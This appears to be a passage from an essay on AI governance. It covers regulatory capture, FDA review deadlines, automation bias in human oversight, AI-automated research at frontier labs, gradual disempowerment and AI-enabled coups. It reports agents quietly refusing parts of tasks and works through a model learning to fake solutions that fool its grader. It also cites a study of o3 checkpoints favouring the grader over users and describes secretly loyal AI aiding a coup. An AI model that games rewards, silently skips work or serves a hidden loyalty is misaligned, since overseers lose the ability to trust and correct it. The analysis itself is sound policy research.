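Private regulators would also have a reason to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark recognised this danger and wanted the government to inspect the regulators and withdraw the licences of those that missed their targets. That could work for common harms. If the target was 20 accidents a year and one regulator's customers had 40, officials would soon notice.

It would work badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe among its customers at 0.1% a year, and a lenient one lets it rise to 1%. The lenient regulator still has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. For most of that time, both regulators would have perfect records, and the lenient one would probably have more customers. New York's garages could also lose their licences, but competition still made them more lenient.

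A government could keep much of the benefit of competition without letting developers choose their regulator. Private regulators would compete to find planted faults accurately and cheaply, and the government would assign more developers to the best ones. Developers would pay a fixed fee.

### How an industry can capture its regulator

All of these proposals assume the government wants strict inspections. The economist George Stigler questioned this in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule gives ten companies an extra $100 million each and costs 300 million consumers $5 each. Consumers lose $1.5 billion and the companies gain only $1 billion, but few people will study a bill or change their vote over $5. The companies will hire lobbyists, so politicians will hear mostly from the companies.

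Economists call the result regulatory capture, where a regulator or law bends towards the interests of the industry it should restrain. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares. When Stigler wrote, the board hadn't allowed any new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

Safety rules can serve the same purpose. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle compared their supporters to the "bootleggers and Baptists" who both wanted bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists wanted people to drink less, and bootleggers wanted a day without legal competitors. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that made the bootleggers richer.

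The investor Marc Andreessen applied this argument to AI in 2023, and it has some force. That May, Sam Altman had suggested to the US Senate that powerful AI models should need a licence. If complying with a licence cost $20 million a year, OpenAI could easily pay, but a start-up with $30 million might have to close. A licensing rule could therefore protect the companies that are already ahead, even if all its supporters were sincere.

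But a rule can serve its stated purpose even if some of its supporters profit from it. Sunday closing might have reduced drinking as well as helping bootleggers, and a licence might prevent a catastrophe as well as protecting OpenAI. It is more useful to ask whom a particular rule burdens. The strictest duties in the California and New York laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small start-up doesn't have to meet them. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he also has a financial interest in the question.

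### The AI industry's influence on policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy experts in early 2024, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most didn't think the industry had already captured American AI policy, but a majority feared that its influence would lead to weak rules or none at all.

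In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies exert this influence through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems politicians discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. In 7, experts mentioned the industry's high status, which can make officials too ready to defer to it.

These figures are counts of what experts mentioned and don't measure how much each method changed a law. The sample was small, and the researchers found some of the experts through people they knew. Wei and colleagues point out that governments need some help from the industry because it knows the most about the technology. Influence becomes capture only when it leads to rules that put private interests ahead of public ones.

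The companies have spent much more on politics since those interviews. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million that year to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safety rules.

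These sums are large for politics but small for the industry. Anthropic alone took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Its donation may reflect a sincere belief in regulation, but stricter rules could also help a company that already spends heavily on safety.

The political scientist Steven Callander thinks this influence could prevent governments from regulating AI if they wait for better evidence. In *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), he describes a race between policymakers and the industry. Policymakers often learn about a technology's harms only after it is in wide use. By then the industry has more money, more employees who vote, and customers who like its products. If the industry becomes too powerful to regulate in four years but the harms become clear only in six, a government that waits for proof will be too late.

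Callander recommends giving an agency authority over AI before anyone knows exactly which rules it should make. He thinks creating a new agency would make capture less likely. A simpler option is to assign AI to one existing agency in advance, so that companies can't shop around for the most favourable one. He also suggests keeping the industry politically divided, for instance by separating the companies with the most money from those with the most employees. Competing companies might then tell politicians about the dangers of each other's products.

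He presents his theory in words and doesn't test it against data. The state laws are some evidence against its most pessimistic version, since Illinois passed a stricter law in 2026 than California did in 2025, even though the industry had grown enormously in between. But an early agency with few duties could also be easy to capture, so it might not act when the evidence arrives.

### A medicines agency that can be too slow or too fast

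Regulators have their own motives even when companies don't control them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cares above all about its reputation. Its most famous success was withholding approval of thalidomide. After a company applied to sell the drug in the United States in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere, and Kelsey became a national hero.

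An agency that gets blamed for dangerous drugs but seldom for delays will tend to be too slow.

Patients can change this if they make delays visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments. Carpenter also studied 450 drugs the agency reviewed between 1977 and 2000, and found that it approved them faster when the disease received more media coverage or had a wealthier patient organisation. Faster approval may have been right in many of these cases, but patients with an obscure disease and no organisation needed their drugs just as much.

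In 1992 Congress tried to speed up the agency. Drug companies began paying fees that allowed the agency to hire more reviewers, and in return it promised to decide most applications within a set time, usually six or twelve months. The median approval time for a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. This was better than Gujarat's old system because companies couldn't use their fees to choose a more lenient reviewer.

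But the deadlines created a new incentive. Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that the FDA approved many more drugs in the last weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs it approved at other times, those it approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the agency's most serious warning.

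If 1% of the other drugs later left the market for safety reasons, odds 5.5 times as high would mean about 5% of the deadline group did. Such withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the data. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among deadline approvals, which makes the pattern more credible. But the deadline may not be the cause, since difficult applications may be more likely to take that long.

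Even if the deadlines led to some bad approvals, the faster system as a whole may have saved lives. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 years to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. A study of the system therefore needs to count both the harm from dangerous approvals and the benefit of shorter delays.

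An AI regulator could fail in the same two ways. If it were blamed only for disasters, it would hold back useful models. If models could go on sale automatically after 30 days, busy officials might stop asking difficult questions as the deadline approached. A better rule would let officials extend a review if they published their reasons. The regulator could also publish estimates of how much its delays harm the public, so that the people affected would have some chance to complain.

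### Whether to regulate at all

Some people argue that governments shouldn't regulate AI because regulators can be captured and make mistakes. This is reasonable if the likely regulator would be worse than none. Gujarat's old audits may have been worse than no audits, since factories paid for them every year and the regulator learned almost nothing reliable. A false certificate can do harm if it persuades people to stop looking for a danger.

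But the argument that officials are self-interested doesn't favour the companies, whose managers have at least as much reason to put their own interests first, so worst-case design has to apply to both. The Gujarat experiment is also direct evidence that a bad inspection system can become a good one without better people. The new system worked mostly by putting the same pool of auditors under different rules. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that it cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

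Another common argument against regulation is that safety rules would let a rival country win the AI race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, responds that no country is likely to keep a lead for long. He cites a comparison showing that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A country that gives up its safety rules for a lead of a few months may still face the resulting danger after the lead is gone.

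This is a good argument against abandoning safety rules altogether, but a lead of a few months could still matter if AI is improving quickly enough. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. Much of the research on that question concerns environmental regulation, so it is weak evidence about AI. How much a rule slows a developer depends on what it requires. A yearly audit by an assigned evaluator would cause much less delay than requiring a licence for every new model.

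Airline deregulation in the United States suggests how to separate useful rules from those that mostly protect an industry. Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of fares and routes but kept the FAA's safety inspections, and flying didn't become more dangerous. An AI law could similarly let any company enter the market and set its own prices, while requiring every developer of a sufficiently dangerous model to admit an inspector it didn't choose.

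## What changes when AI systems take over decisions from people

An inspector can influence a factory's owner by threatening to close the factory, because the owner wants to keep it open. Most safeguards also work by giving people something to gain or lose. A company can pay someone to do a job well, a court can fine or jail them for doing it badly, and colleagues can shame or persuade them. Large projects also need many people, any of whom might object.

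AI systems could weaken these safeguards if people still approve decisions but stop really checking them, or if companies no longer need those people at all.

### People who stay formally in charge

Many laws require a person to oversee automated decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about algorithms such as those that produce the risk scores some American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. Some of these policies restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, others leave the final decision to an official, and the strictest require "meaningful" human review.

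Green concluded that people can't reliably do what policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms expect of them. The policies can also do harm, because they make a poor algorithm look safe and let the agency that bought it blame the official who followed its advice. Green would instead make agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that their staff can catch its mistakes, and get public approval before using it.

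Much of the evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. People can also fail by ignoring advice. The same paper cites judges in Kentucky who at first followed a risk score's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits.

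Green's conclusion may be too pessimistic about people who have a reason to check. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no such bias in four others. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies without the bias used experts doing familiar work, and the studies that did find it among such experts found much weaker evidence. There are few studies, but careless oversight seems to be partly a problem of incentives.

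A reviewer has less incentive to check an AI's work as the AI gets better. Suppose a check takes $20 worth of the reviewer's time and catches any error, and missing an error costs the reviewer $1,000 in lost pay and embarrassment. If 5% of the AI's work contains errors, a check saves the reviewer $50 on average and is worth doing. If a better model makes errors in 0.5% of its work, a check saves the reviewer $5 on average, less than the $20 of time it takes. But if each missed error costs the public $100,000, the same check still saves the public $500 on average.

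Airport screeners have a similar problem because they hardly ever see a real weapon, so their X-ray machines sometimes show them a fake one. If a company planted errors in another 2.5% of the AI's work and penalised reviewers as much for missing those as for missing real ones, a check would be worth $30 to the reviewer, more than it costs.

Time pressure makes automation bias more dangerous, according to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), which recommends that pathologists keep practising their own skills so they can still recognise a wrong diagnosis. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that a system can change what people pay attention to and how confident they feel, even if they still make the final decision. For example, if an AI system drafts a risk report, the chief executive still signs the release decision, but the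 system has influenced which test results appear on the first page.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Under a separate article, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or forbids paying overseers by the number of decisions they approve.

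The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them a few days before, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The rules cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing. A frontier developer that uses AI to write code or plan experiments would normally fall outside them.

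### How much of the work AI already does

Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its products in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, and over 90% in September, according to a securities filing. Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines of code overstates its productivity gains. But The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. Reviewers are therefore likely to feel pressure to approve code quickly.

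AI's share of the research is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, using a scale from Epoch AI. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research and worked fully autonomously on none of it.

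About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company said it screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. That is nearly 400 decisions a second, so software must have done almost all the screening. Reviewing just the blocked actions, of which there were more than 21,000, would take one person four months of full-time work at two minutes each.

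Screening an AI agent's actions doesn't reveal what it fails to do. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), on Anthropic's August risk report, describes agents that refused to do parts of a task without anyone noticing for three days.

METR spent 11 weeks examining the effect of AI on Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models.

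Outsiders can't fully check these results either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including one that was inconvenient for Anthropic, and say where it had relied on redacted evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

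### Rules that start too late

Most AI laws impose their strictest duties when a company releases a model. By then the model may have spent months helping to build its successor. If a company uses a dangerous system only internally, there are no customer complaints or press reviews to alert a regulator. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that outsiders learn about automated AI research almost entirely from the patchy information that companies choose to release.

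Kwon and Casper found several gaps in how the rules cover internal deployment. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. The EU's rules probably cover internal deployment in most cases, but companies must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would ban the deployment of models that break its rules, but it counts a model as deployed only once someone outside the company can use it.

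Internal systems also change continuously. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further on the company's own code in February and let it direct other AI systems. By March the model could be much more capable, but if the company had judged each change minor, it wouldn't have to report any of them separately, and regulators in California and New York would receive only their usual quarterly summary.

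A better rule could apply from the moment a developer lets a model change important code or start training runs without asking a person first. Someone has to grant those permissions, so the rule would have a clear starting point that an inspector could check in computer records.

### What happens when institutions no longer need people

If AI systems replace enough workers, people could lose influence over much more than AI companies. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It has roughly four premises:

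1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, purchases and consent.
2. AI systems will become able to do most of the work at a lower cost.
3. Competition will push institutions to replace people, even if their leaders would prefer not to.
4. Votes and legal rights won't protect people well enough once institutions no longer need them.

If all four are true, people could gradually lose control of their institutions without anyone planning it, and might be unable to get it back.

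Oil-rich countries provide some evidence for the first premise. A government with plenty of oil money depends less on taxpayers, and the political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. But Norway discovered a large oil field in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong.

The fourth premise is more doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote and younger people expect to grow old. However, a vote matters only if officials, police and soldiers act on the result, and AI could replace many of them too.

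Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). So far, anyone who tries to seize power illegally has needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to take control of the country, but members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

An AI system that obeyed only the country's leader would not refuse in this way. Davidson and colleagues also worry that someone could train a system to be secretly loyal to them before an army adopts it, or that a few people could keep the most powerful models to themselves. They recommend training AI systems not to help with coups, having auditors search for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no small group has sole control of the most powerful models.

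Staff at AI companies could also lose bargaining power. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to resign, which worked because the company could hardly build new models without them. If AI did most of the research, such a threat would be less effective. That would make it easier for a board to dismiss a popular chief executive, but also for a reckless chief executive to ignore the staff.

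### The case that people will keep control

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new technology affects the economy only after organisations have rebuilt their work around it, which can take decades. Factories gained little from electricity until owners had redesigned whole buildings and retrained their workers.

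Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain in control, partly because businesses want systems they can control. More and more jobs would consist of instructing and supervising AI systems. Engineers can also limit a system's permissions, monitor it and set it to shut off automatically, which helps even if the system is unreliable.

The evidence from 2026 on how quickly AI is being adopted is mixed. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) report that OpenAI's annual revenue rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. Growth this fast is hard to reconcile with slow adoption, but the two companies' combined revenue is still only about a thousandth of the world's economic output. In a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March, 81%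 had tried AI chatbots in their research but only 20% used agents that write and run code.

People still make many of the important choices. In a study of about 400,000 programming sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. But Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that in another study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks.

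Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right about most of the economy but not about frontier developers. These companies can adopt AI quickly because they build it themselves, do most of their work on computers and can often test the results automatically. Their decisions also matter most for AI safety. Their commercial reasons to keep control are limited, because they bear only part of the harm from a failure.

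### Incentives for the owner

Incentives for the company that owns an AI system should still work after the system replaces its employees, because the company still has money to lose. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him, and ordered it to pay him about C$812. California passed a law in 2025 that stops companies from defending themselves in court by arguing that their AI system caused the harm autonomously.

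Individual managers become harder to punish, because prosecutors often have to prove that someone knew what was happening. If an AI system made the decision and no manager looked at it, perhaps nobody knew. Britain dealt with a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis by requiring banks to name a senior manager responsible for each important part of the business. An AI law could require developers to name someone responsible for everything their internal agents do. That person would have a strong reason to ask for better monitoring.

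### Why a training reward is not like pay

Developers train AI systems with rewards, which are scores that a program uses to adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A salary works differently, because it is an offer to someone who already wants money. Rewards normally stop when training ends. Promising a trained model a bonus may affect what it does, as any other instruction might, but nobody can rely on it to want the money.

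Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared these rewards to contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen. Training rewards have the same problem. Suppose a robot earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room, and its designers forget to penalize it for knocking over a vase in the way. The robot will knock the vase over if it stands on the quickest route, whereas a human worker would walk around it, because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps in the worker's contract.

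Even when an AI model can recognize what people want, training can teach it to pursue a high score instead. Suppose a model can honestly solve 60% of its programming tasks and gets one point for each solution the grading program accepts. It could also submit fake solutions, and the grading program would catch 20% of them. Faking would earn an average of 0.8 points per task and honest work 0.6, so training would make faking more common. Deducting a point for each fake caught would make the averages equal, but undetected fakes would still earn full marks, so the model could learn to produce fakes that are harder to catch.

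In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training has this kind of effect. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

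This result comes from a single training run, and companies also give the models they sell safety training, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in products. But it is good evidence that reward training can teach a model to please its grader. Such a model may behave better in a test than in actual use, which makes safety tests harder to interpret. Evaluators should find out what a developer rewarded during training and test models in situations that don't look like tests.

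### AI systems as actors in their own right

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that the law should stop treating every AI system as just a product, because some systems now exercise power themselves, for instance by screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. They propose treating these systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. They don't claim that AI systems are conscious or should be legal persons.

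This approach could help regulators notice harms that a single lawsuit would miss. If thousands of employers used the same model to choose candidates, it could shut someone out of a whole profession, even though no single employer had much power over them. But checks and balances may work poorly between AI systems. Madison relied on officials with separate ambitions to check one another, whereas a company and its regulator might both use copies of the same model, which would probably make the same mistakes.

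Critics also fear that owners would blame the AI system to avoid responsibility, as Air Canada tried to do. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, partly because this status could let manufacturers escape liability. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues avoid some of this danger by rejecting personhood, but a law based on their idea would still need to state clearly that the owner must pay.

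In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting some advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. A system with its own goals could then gain more from trading with people than from fighting them, and would have something to lose by breaking the law. Ordinary incentives would then work on AI systems, but only on those with lasting goals that money could serve. A system that earned and invested its own money might also need people less and less, the danger Kulveit and colleagues warn about.
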